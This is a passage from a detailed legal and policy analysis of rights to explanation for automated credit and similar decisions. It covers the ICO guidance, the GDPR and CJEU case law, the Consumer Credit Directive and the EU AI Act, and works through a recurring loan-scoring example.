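Most of the technical advice is in the third task, building a system that can supply the chosen explanations. The ICO's *Task 3* recommends interpretable models for social or demographic data because of the risk of bias. It adds that the standards of justification in credit "largely dictate" fully transparent systems. If a credit model uses the location of an applicant's phone, the lender should record what it is supposed to show about the applicant. The ICO found that some banks and insurers already use interpretable models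 for decisions about customers and keep black-box "challenger" models for comparison. If staff see a challenger's results while making decisions, the ICO wants the bank to explain the challenger to the same standard.

The ICO permits black-box models when an organisation has considered the risks and has suitable methods for explaining the output. It lists LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among these methods, and suggests "fidelity", its word for faithfulness, as the main goal. It also recommends combining methods to show how the model works, how the inputs affect the result separately and together, and what would have changed the decision. For the refused applicant, this combination would reveal both the 20 bonus points and the need for two changes, so a lender that used it would be unlikely to mention only income in its letter.

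But the combination is optional, and the ICO asks each organisation to judge whether counterfactual explanations suit its purpose. Suppose the lender had a black-box model that gave the same four scores, and used SHAP alone to explain them. Task 3 sets no minimum level of fidelity and no rule for choosing the reference case, so the lender could still choose a reference case that left the payment record out of the explanation.

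The fourth task is to turn the model's results into reasons that people can understand. Since most models find correlations, not causes, the ICO's *Task 4* tells organisations to check whether those correlations make sense in the case at hand. For example, a loan officer might find that an applicant missed a payment because of a fault at the bank, in which case the missed payment is weak evidence about the applicant.

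The fifth task is to prepare officers for this. The ICO calls the people who use a model's output "implementers" and wants them to learn the model's limits, so that they neither accept every score nor ignore them all. If the model's decision goes straight to the applicant, the system itself has to produce an explanation the applicant can understand.

The last task is presentation. The ICO suggests putting the most important explanations in a first layer and making the rest easy to find, since too much detail can tire readers, reveal trade secrets or help people game the system. For the loan, the first layer could be three sentences: "We refused your application because you have neither a regular income nor a clean payment record. You would have needed both. To ask for a review by a member of staff, contact our lending team." A second layer could describe the data, the fairness checks and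 the error rates.

David Leslie and Morgan Briggs of The Alan Turing Institute published a workbook in 2021 on machine learning in children's social care. It condenses the guidance of the ICO and the Institute and adds a group exercise to help organisations practise, based on two workshops they helped run in January 2021. Participants read the summary, make notes on a set of questions, and then work together through a case study with a checklist.

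In social care, for example, one task affects the next. Leslie and Briggs warn that designers and users of a black-box model cannot guard properly against hidden bias when the system uses social data. A council that wanted to predict which families needed help would therefore prioritise fairness in the first task, and check in the second whether its records represented all families equally well. In the third, it would look for an interpretable model. Its social workers would then have to turn a score into reasons that fitted a particular family, and would need training in when to disagree with the score. The council would also have to decide what to tell the family and when; Leslie and Briggs advise telling people about an AI-assisted decision before making it.

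### Named roles and written records

Part 3 divides this work between jobs, whereas NIST's principles do not specify who should do it. In the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, the product manager decides what explanations the system must provide and looks after the system until it is retired. The development team builds and tests the model and extracts the explanations. Implementers, such as loan officers, weigh the output against other evidence. The compliance team, which includes the data protection officer, checks that the organisation follows the law and its own policies. Senior managers have overall responsibility. In a small firm, one person may do several of these jobs.

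An organisation that buys its AI system remains primarily responsible for explaining the decisions made with it. The lender would need to learn from the software company how the model works, and if the product did not provide explanations, the lender might need a second model alongside it to do so. The lender therefore cannot simply blame its supplier. However, the guidance does not give the lender any new right to information, so a lender whose contract did not secure access to the formula could be unable to meet this responsibility.

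The ICO's *Policies and procedures* lists 13 areas for an organisation to cover. One is appointing a policy owner, who monitors and enforces the rules on explanation. Another is keeping an audit trail, which might give each explanation a reference number, a time stamp and a link to the text. The ICO's *Documentation* suggests records for eight stages, from the decision to use AI to the delivery of the explanation. These records include the reasons for choosing the model, the test results and a history of every version, so that a lender, for example, can tell which version it used when it refused a particular applicant.

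The ICO can ask for these documents and the organisation's tests of its explanations in an audit. An auditor could find out who was responsible for the applicant's letter, retrieve it, and ask why the lender chose those reasons. This is a clear advance on NIST's principles. The guidance is less clear about what would count as a failure. The ICO describes its list of policies as "only a guide" and lets each organisation decide which records it needs. As with the records that Brandes tested, a complete file could still contain a misleading letter, and the guidance sets no test for the letter to pass.

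### The first year of use

Length was a common complaint, and the last annexe of the 2020 edition by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute begins on page 130. The ICO reported that several people who responded to the earlier draft objected that nothing in it was written from the point of view of the person receiving the decision. Others asked for templates, including spreadsheets for the steps in Part 2.

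A year after the guidance was published, the ICO consulted 56 organisations that used AI and personal data to make decisions about customers. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*, reports that they found the guidance useful and clear but too long. Some thought parts of it suited large organisations better than small firms or those without technical staff. The ICO responded with a separate summary and promised to add case studies.

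Hackston, a policy officer at the ICO, writes that the guidance was having "a material impact" among the participants. Hackston bases this on the opinions of organisations that gave explanations, and does not report whether the people who received the explanations understood decisions better or found decisions easier to challenge, which was the guidance's aim.

### The law since February 2026

When the guidance came out, the EU's GDPR still applied in the UK. Its Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless certain conditions applied. The UK GDPR, which took over at the end of 2020, kept this right until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes the ICO as describing the change as a move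 "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Article 22 remains in force in the EU.

A lender may now generally automate loan refusals if it gives applicants information about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation. It requires organisations to inform people when they first collect personal data, when someone asks for a copy of their data, and when they make an automated decision. Inside Privacy reports that the draft tells organisations to avoid overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. For the refused applicant, that suggests a plain statement about income and payment record rather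 than a copy of the formula.

The new articles apply only if no person had a meaningful part in the decision. Under the draft, a reviewer must be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designer finishes before any real decision is made. The ICO also excludes systems that only apply rules people have already set, such as a payment terminal that rejects certain types of card. If a computer learned the lending model's points from data, the articles very likely apply. If managers chose the points, the lender could argue that the software only applies their rules, even though the applicant would get the same score and refusal.

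The lender would also fall outside Articles 22A to 22D if a loan officer properly reviewed each case. Under the 2020 guidance, it should still explain each decision, including how the officer used the score, so the guidance remains important for decisions that people make with AI.

Organisations do not always recognise when their decisions lack meaningful human involvement. In a report on recruitment, also from March 2026, the ICO drew on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers. Many said that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that staff often had no meaningful involvement. Some applicants may therefore be missing safeguards they are legally entitled to. The ICO also wants applicants to know how accurate a recruitment tool is, which would count as a safety and performance explanation under the 2020 guidance.

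The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. As of June, the ICO (2026) had not yet issued the final guidance or developed the statutory code on AI and automated decisions that the guidance will inform. The 2020 guidance was still under review in July, according to a notice on the ICO's *Part 3*. A British lender that wanted the ICO's advice on explaining a refusal that summer could consult the draft, which covers the new articles, or the 2020 guidance, which is much fuller but was written for the old article.

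## The right to an explanation in EU data protection and credit law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can fully automate its refusals only if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the applicant can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

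The word "explanation" appears only in the non-binding recital 71, not in either article, so lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the main question in February 2025.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. An automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had found her not creditworthy enough. The dispute led to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, Case C-203/22).

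CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to disclose the logic behind its assessment. The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough and that the firm had broken Article 15(1)(h), or at least had failed to give proper reasons for withholding the information. That decision became final, but the firm disclosed nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the firm had already done enough, so CK took the case back to court.

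The information CK did receive contradicted the refusal. It included a score and showed that her credit standing was very good, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what the firm owed her, and appointed an expert. The expert thought that the firm had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
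- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check these, the firm was also to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. In the loan example, the lender would hand over the formula, the applicant's two zeros, its definitions of a regular income and a clean payment record, and a year of other people's scores. The applicant could then check whether every score was 0, 30, 40 or 90, the only scores the formula can produce.

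### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this. The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both useful and intelligible. Article 12 of the GDPR separately requires plain language and a concise, accessible form.

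The CJEU then reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot contest it. The court read Article 15(1)(h) in the light of recital 71 and concluded that it gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the system is, so that the person can understand which data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the CJEU did not call it one and left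 the national court to decide whether to use it.

The expert's list therefore did not become a legal minimum. CK could get her input data, but only through the general right in Article 15 to see one's personal data and check that they are correct. If the firm had withheld the profile it actually produced for the phone operator, she was also entitled to that profile and to an explanation of why it differed from the "equal weighting" result.

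Some national courts had required less. Metikoš and Ausloos (2024) collected cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*. Drawing on their work, Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required only aggregate weights, meaning the importance of each factor across all cases, and that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Aggregate weights alone seem unlikely to satisfy a right to an explanation of one's own result.

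The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify what the firm told her. The CJEU gave no direct answer. The explanation must cover what the firm "actually applied", so an unfaithful one breaks the law, but the person receiving it may be unable to tell. CK had grounds for suspicion only because she was refused despite a good score. A data protection authority is better placed to check, since Article 58 lets it demand all the information it needs from the controller. In practice, regulators and courts will have to do most of the checking.

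A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

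A person who gets no proper explanation can complain to the authority, sue, and claim compensation for any damage. Authorities can fine a controller up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these rights. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber with Article 22. Unlike NIST's principles and the British guidance, the GDPR carries sanctions.

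### When a credit score is itself a decision

The phone operator refused CK's contract using a score supplied by Dun & Bradstreet. A scoring firm could once argue that it made no decisions and so fell outside Article 22, while its customer could say it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarises it, producing a score is an automated decision if the lender gives the score a determining role. In the CJEU's words, the lender must draw "strongly" on it. The judgment sets no percentage, so a lender that departs from the score in, say, one case out of ten could dispute whether it draws strongly on the score.

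Suppose a credit agency gives an applicant a score of 0, and the lender always refuses anyone below 60. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency has made an automated decision and must explain it. But the lender set the threshold, and the agency may not know what it is. In that case, the agency can explain the score but can't tell the applicant what would have led to approval.

If the lender instead buys the model and runs it on its own computers, the software company never handles the applicant's data, so it is not the controller and owes the applicant nothing under Article 15. The lender must explain the model and, as under the British guidance, needs a contract that gives it the formula. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs.

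### The Consumer Credit Directive

If a loan officer properly considers each application, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 18(8) of the second Consumer Credit Directive, which the EU adopted in 2023, still applies, because it covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that "involves" automated processing of personal data. An applicant therefore has the right to an explanation even if the officer looks at the automated score, reads the file and thinks carefully before refusing.

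The applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, express a view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Because the lender has the duty to explain, the lender cannot simply refer the applicant to a credit agency. Since the explanation must cover effects on the decision, it should also include the threshold of 60, which an agency explaining only its score could omit.

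Article 18(3) of the directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate. An applicant's regular income and payment record fit this description. A lender would struggle to justify scoring applicants on their friends' social media accounts.

But unlike the GDPR's right, this one covers only consumer credit, so it would probably not have helped CK, who wanted a phone contract. Article 86 of the AI Act adds another right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski concludes that this right has no role in credit scoring.

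Member states had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. A consumer cannot normally enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so a refused applicant in a country that is late with its legislation would have to rely on the GDPR in the meantime. That applicant would have no right to an explanation if a loan officer had made the decision.

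### Letters the lender might send

If the lender's system makes the decision alone, the following letters would all be true of the refused applicant. The assessments of these letters apply the wording of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, and a court could disagree with some of them.

| Letter | Likely position under the judgment |
|---|---|
| "Your score is 40R + 30P + 20RP = 0." | Not enough, because the applicant cannot tell what it means |
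| "Compared with our reference applicant, your income cost you 40 points." | Not enough, because it hides the use of the payment record |
| "Your income cost you 50 points and your payment record 40." | Doubtful: it names both inputs but not what would have changed the decision |
| "A regular income would have raised your score to 40." | Doubtful: it describes a different score but the same refusal |
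| "We would have approved you with both a regular income and a clean payment record." | Probably enough |

The second letter uses the reference case that gave the payment record a share of 0, a choice that neither NIST nor the British guidance ruled out. The CJEU did not discuss reference cases, but it requires the controller to make clear which personal data it used. The lender would therefore have to mention the payment record even if its preferred calculation gave that record no share of the refusal.

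The fourth letter relies on an ambiguity in the word "result". The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have led to a different "result", and elsewhere gave a credit profile as an example of a result. On that reading, a score of 40 instead of 0 is a different result, even though the lender would still refuse. A court that considered the purpose of the right would presumably ask about the decision as well as the score, especially where the lender made both.

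Even the last letter only explains the refusal and does not justify it.

### Explanation or justification

Górski, who wants borrowers to receive a justification as well, points out that methods such as LIME and SHAP mainly help developers find faults in their models. Researchers showed lawyers passages in which such methods had marked the most influential fragments, and the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a bank meets its legal duty by forwarding such output to customers.

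The proposed remedy borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons for accepting it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the verdict, but doesn't have to explain the brain activity that led to it. A judge who relies on an expert witness must still give this justification and cannot merely report that the expert decided the case. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score.

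This view has some official support. Under guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, a controller should tell people, among other things, why the categories of data are pertinent, why the profile is relevant to the decision, and how it uses the profile. Górski also notes that the Berlin data protection authority has required a justification for an automated decision. *An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, arguing that legal explanations presuppose causes and normative reasons, which most machine learning systems cannot meaningfully provide.

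The CJEU has already answered part of the complaint, since a bank can no longer comply by sending a formula. Relying on justification instead would also let a bank hide a discriminatory reason behind an innocuous one. The French researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare a remote algorithm to a nightclub bouncer who has orders to turn away people of colour but can blame a guest's shoes. In AlgorithmWatch's *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, they describe a proof that a single explanation from a remote system cannot be trusted. Górski suggests that language models could one day write justifications for banks but warns that they invent facts, so checking the justifications against the real mechanism would become more important.

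Technical explanations can also be more useful than Górski allows. The main test in the argument is whether borrowers receive knowledge they can act on. From "You would have needed both", a counterfactual explanation produced by a technical method, an applicant learns not to reapply after fixing only one problem. The applicant would not learn this from a defence of the lender's default statistics.

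Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the applicant first gets an explanation of the automated processing and can then request a review of the decision. The review is the natural place for the lender to defend its model and threshold, after the applicant has learned which facts affected the decision.

### Connecting legal duties to technical methods

None of these laws specifies an explanation method or a minimum level of faithfulness. Researchers have tried to work out what the laws imply, but according to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most of the academic literature meant to bridge law and explainable AI fails to do so.

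*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers and others, shows why this is difficult. It lists 17 properties that the law might demand of an explanation. One is correctness, the paper's term for faithfulness. Others include whether identical inputs always get identical explanations, whether people can object to an explanation, and whether a record of it is kept for later examination. The paper finds that each area of law needs a different combination of properties. For example, a company director relying on a model's advice needs to check that the advice is plausible, while a rejected borrower needs grounds to question the decision. Existing methods do not fully meet these needs, especially the need for correctness. An organisation can compare several methods to look for errors, but there is no established way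 to resolve disagreements between them.

Others have made progress on translating legal duties into technical requirements. Sovrano and colleagues asked a legal expert to group the AI Act's duties into requirements and to state, for each requirement, whether faithfulness, robustness and low complexity are mandatory, desirable or unspecified. They then ranked explanation methods by how well they matched these requirements. *How should an explanation be?* also maps technical aims to legal ones, and treats explanation and justification as parts of one repeated process. Such mappings depend on how their makers interpret vague provisions, but they show that the translation is feasible.

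Courts could also fill some of the gaps without waiting for researchers. For example, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment did not settle how much error is tolerable when a lender explains a complex model with an approximation.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A more fundamental criticism applies even to faithful explanations. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should, by a lender's own standards, make it reverse a refusal. For example, a lender might lend to anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. A refusal is then wrong on the evidence if the applicant's data imply a 95% chance and the model has underestimated it, and wrong in fact if the applicant would have repaid, whatever the data implied.

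They prove that common explanation methods establish neither, even when the person using them has sound intuitions about lending. A counterfactual explanation might reveal that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of getting it, which seems absurd. If LIME's simple model fits closely enough, this proves that the lender's model misjudges someone with similar data, but that person may not be the applicant, and the error may be too small to change any decision. The same limit applies to Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer. Most models make some mistakes, so finding one among similar cases is weak evidence that this refusal was wrong.

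Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model could behave, and they show that many popular explanation methods fail this test for complex models.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence, one of which is disagreement between equally good models. A developer makes many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices give models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose three of ten such models would approve an applicant and seven would refuse. Whichever answer is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong about this person. That figure describes the group of models, not the probability that this refusal is wrong, so it looks more like a reason to review the refusal than to reverse it.

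The applicant's data may also contain an error that would change the decision once corrected. To check this, the applicant needs to see the data and try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. Finally, the applicant may have relevant evidence that the model did not use. For example, a newcomer with a regular job and no local payment record scores 40 in the lending model, but could submit several years of clean payment records from another country.

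They argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to all of this. The right to express a view would cover the foreign records, and the right to an explanation could cover trial inputs and the level of disagreement between models. They acknowledge that training extra models and reading extra submissions costs money, and that trial inputs could expose trade secrets, but reply that a lender unable to support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision. They conclude that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply. The CJEU has not gone that far. It gives people access to their data but has suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough to make the logic clear.

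An applicant does not have to prove a decision wrong to contest it. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly shows missed payments, and the lender writes that a clean record would have led to approval. The applicant, knowing the record is clean, sends bank statements, and the score rises from 40 to 90. The explanation showed the applicant where to look for the error, though it did not prove there was one. This works less well when a decision uses hundreds of inputs, because the letter may name one fact while the mistake is in another. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) finds counterfactual explanations inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation, but argues that a modified approach would make decisions easier to contest.

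The proof also does not cover discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately consider only whether a decision fits the lender's own standards, and accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds. A counterfactual explanation that reveals age discrimination, as in Górski's example, would support a complaint even if the model predicted the risk of default perfectly.

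## The EU AI Act's duties to explain high-risk systems

The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive place the duty to explain on the organisation that controls the applicant's data or decides on the loan. Neither requires the software company that built the model to help. The duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, begin with that company and cover a system from its design to its effects on people.

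The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking and border control. AI in a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk. A provider that sells in the EU has to comply even if it is based elsewhere, according to the scope clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

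The lending model would be high-risk if a computer had learned its points from past loans. If the lender's managers had chosen the points, the software company could argue that the model is not AI, because recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The same argument arose under the ICO's draft guidance.

### From the developer's files to the refused borrower

Five provisions deal with explanation, and each has a different recipient.

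| Provision | Who owes it | Who receives it | What it would contain for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Software company | Authorities | The formula, the reasons for its design, test results |
| Logs (Article 12) | Software company builds the function; both companies keep the logs they control | Lender and authorities | A record of each use of the model |
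| Instructions (Article 13) | Software company | Lender | What a score means, and when it is unreliable |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Software company designs for it; lender supplies the staff | Loan officer | The means to question or override a score |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Lender | Borrower | The part the score played, and the main elements of the refusal |

The technical documentation contains the fullest account of the model. Annex IV requires it to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises, and how much the different parameters matter. The provider must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the outputs. Anyone who read the documentation would learn about the 20 bonus points, but the provider prepares it for the authorities, and neither the lender nor the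 borrower has a general right to see it.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square, the Act lists what the log must contain, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for credit scoring. A log with the time and the score but not the values of R and P would make a refusal hard to check later, yet the software company could argue that it met the requirement. Logs must be kept for at least six months, though financial law may require longer.

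Under the GDPR and the British guidance, the lender had to explain a model it might know little about. Article 13 addresses this problem by requiring the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain an output.

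This may still not give the lender what it needs to explain a decision. An instruction such as "a higher score means a lower risk of default" would help a loan officer interpret a score, but not see why an applicant received it. Article 13 requires enough transparency for providers and deployers to meet their duties under Section 3 of Chapter III, while the duty to explain a decision to the person affected is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. A provider could therefore argue that it does not have to equip the lender to write that explanation. If the model had only two inputs, each with two possible values, the lender could run all four combinations through it and work out why an applicant received a given score. With hundreds of inputs, the lender would need an explanation tool, either from the provider or its own.

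Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override it. For example, a loan officer who sees only "40, refuse" has no reason to set aside a newcomer's score, but could do so if they knew that the lending model treats newcomers like people who have missed payments.

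A lender that substantially modifies the model becomes its provider and takes on the duties in Articles 11 to 14. Since July 2026 the Act has specified the help the original company must then give, including technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing. The original company does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

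### Who can use Article 86

Article 86 (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision.

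The right has three exceptions. It does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Other EU or national law can restrict it, and it does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the right is likely to have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

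For ordinary consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over Article 86. But that directive protects only people who borrow for private purposes, while Annex III covers the creditworthiness of any natural person. If a self-employed plumber is refused a loan for a work van after a loan officer properly considered the application, the directive doesn't apply because the loan is for business, and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply because the decision was not automated. Of these three laws, only the AI Act would give the plumber a right to an explanation, through Article 86. The same would be true for a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had considered an AI score.

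The lender would have to tell the plumber about "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision". This is broader than the GDPR's "logic involved" because it includes the officer's own reasons. If the officer also thought that the plumber had too few customers, the letter should mention it. But the duty may also be narrower, because it might not require the lender to explain the score. The lender could write, "Our system scored you 0, and our officer relied on this to refuse you." That describes the system's role, and the lender could argue that the score was the main element. The plumber would still not know that income and payment record had produced it.

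That letter does not seem to serve the purpose of the right. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, an explanation under Article 86 should give people a foundation for exercising their rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must let consumers challenge a decision effectively. A court that followed the CJEU's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet* would probably agree, since the plumber cannot challenge a bare zero. However, Article 86 does not itself entitle the plumber to a review, so the plumber would need another law, such as one against discrimination, to make the lender reconsider.

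### Inspections and fines

Before a credit-scoring system goes on sale, the software company assesses it, declares that it complies with the Act and registers it in an EU database, without a check by any outside body. Afterwards, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can inspect the documentation and training data, and can demand the source code if other ways of checking have failed. For banks and other regulated lenders, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. The authority could recalculate a loan applicant's score and compare the result with the lender's letter, which the applicant cannot do.

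Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to this authority. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get documents through it. If the plumber suspected discrimination, an equality body could obtain the technical file, which the plumber has no right to read.

The Commission's AI Office, not a national authority, supervises some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. When an employer buys a recruitment tool of this kind, the AI Office supervises the provider, while national authorities still supervise the employer.

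Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's main duties or the deployer's duties in Article 26. For smaller companies, the lower figure is the limit. The duty to explain in Article 86 is not on this list. Member states must set effective penalties for any breach of the Act, so a lender that refuses to explain could still face a fine, but the amount would depend on the country. The Act sets an EU-wide ceiling of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving misleading information to an authority, but none for giving it to a loan applicant.

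### Whether the right already applies

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They mainly cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements in Articles 11 to 14, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. Austria's social affairs ministry had already told consumers to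 expect the Article 86 right on that day in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025).

Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it. The plumber could argue that Annex III is a plain list that includes credit scoring. The lender would reply that a listed system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which does not apply until December 2027. Article 6 also exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task, so a deployer cannot always tell from the list alone whether a system is high-risk.

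The lender has a second argument in Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was on the market before the new starting date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Every system in use in December 2026 predates the new starting date, so on a literal reading, no lender owes an Article 86 explanation yet.

The same provision will limit the right after 2027. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling units of the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. A lender that bought the scoring model in 2029 might therefore owe the plumber no explanation if the software company had first sold the model in 2026. This would depend largely on whether recalculating the points from newer loans counts as a significant design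 change. Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030.

Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but that duty is among those postponed. Until it applies, someone with a right to an explanation under Article 86 may not know that such a system was used.

### The missing standards and guidelines

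The AI Act leaves the details of phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that recognised European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing them.

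The standards have taken longer than planned. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the board overseeing CEN and CENELEC's work adopted two decisions in autumn 2025 to help the committee. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council still described the standards as delayed. They told the Commission to have the necessary support in place before the postponed duties begin.

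Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the standard-writing process and writes the rules for its own products behind closed doors. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not done enough to make the process open, inclusive and accountable.

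The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken steps to hold the standards bodies to account, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more civil society groups. Anjinho still made suggestions and asked the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

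A standard could settle questions about explanation that the Act leaves open, such as how to choose a reference case. Software companies would have good reason to prefer a loose rule, and few of the borrowers who would have good reason to object sit on technical committees.

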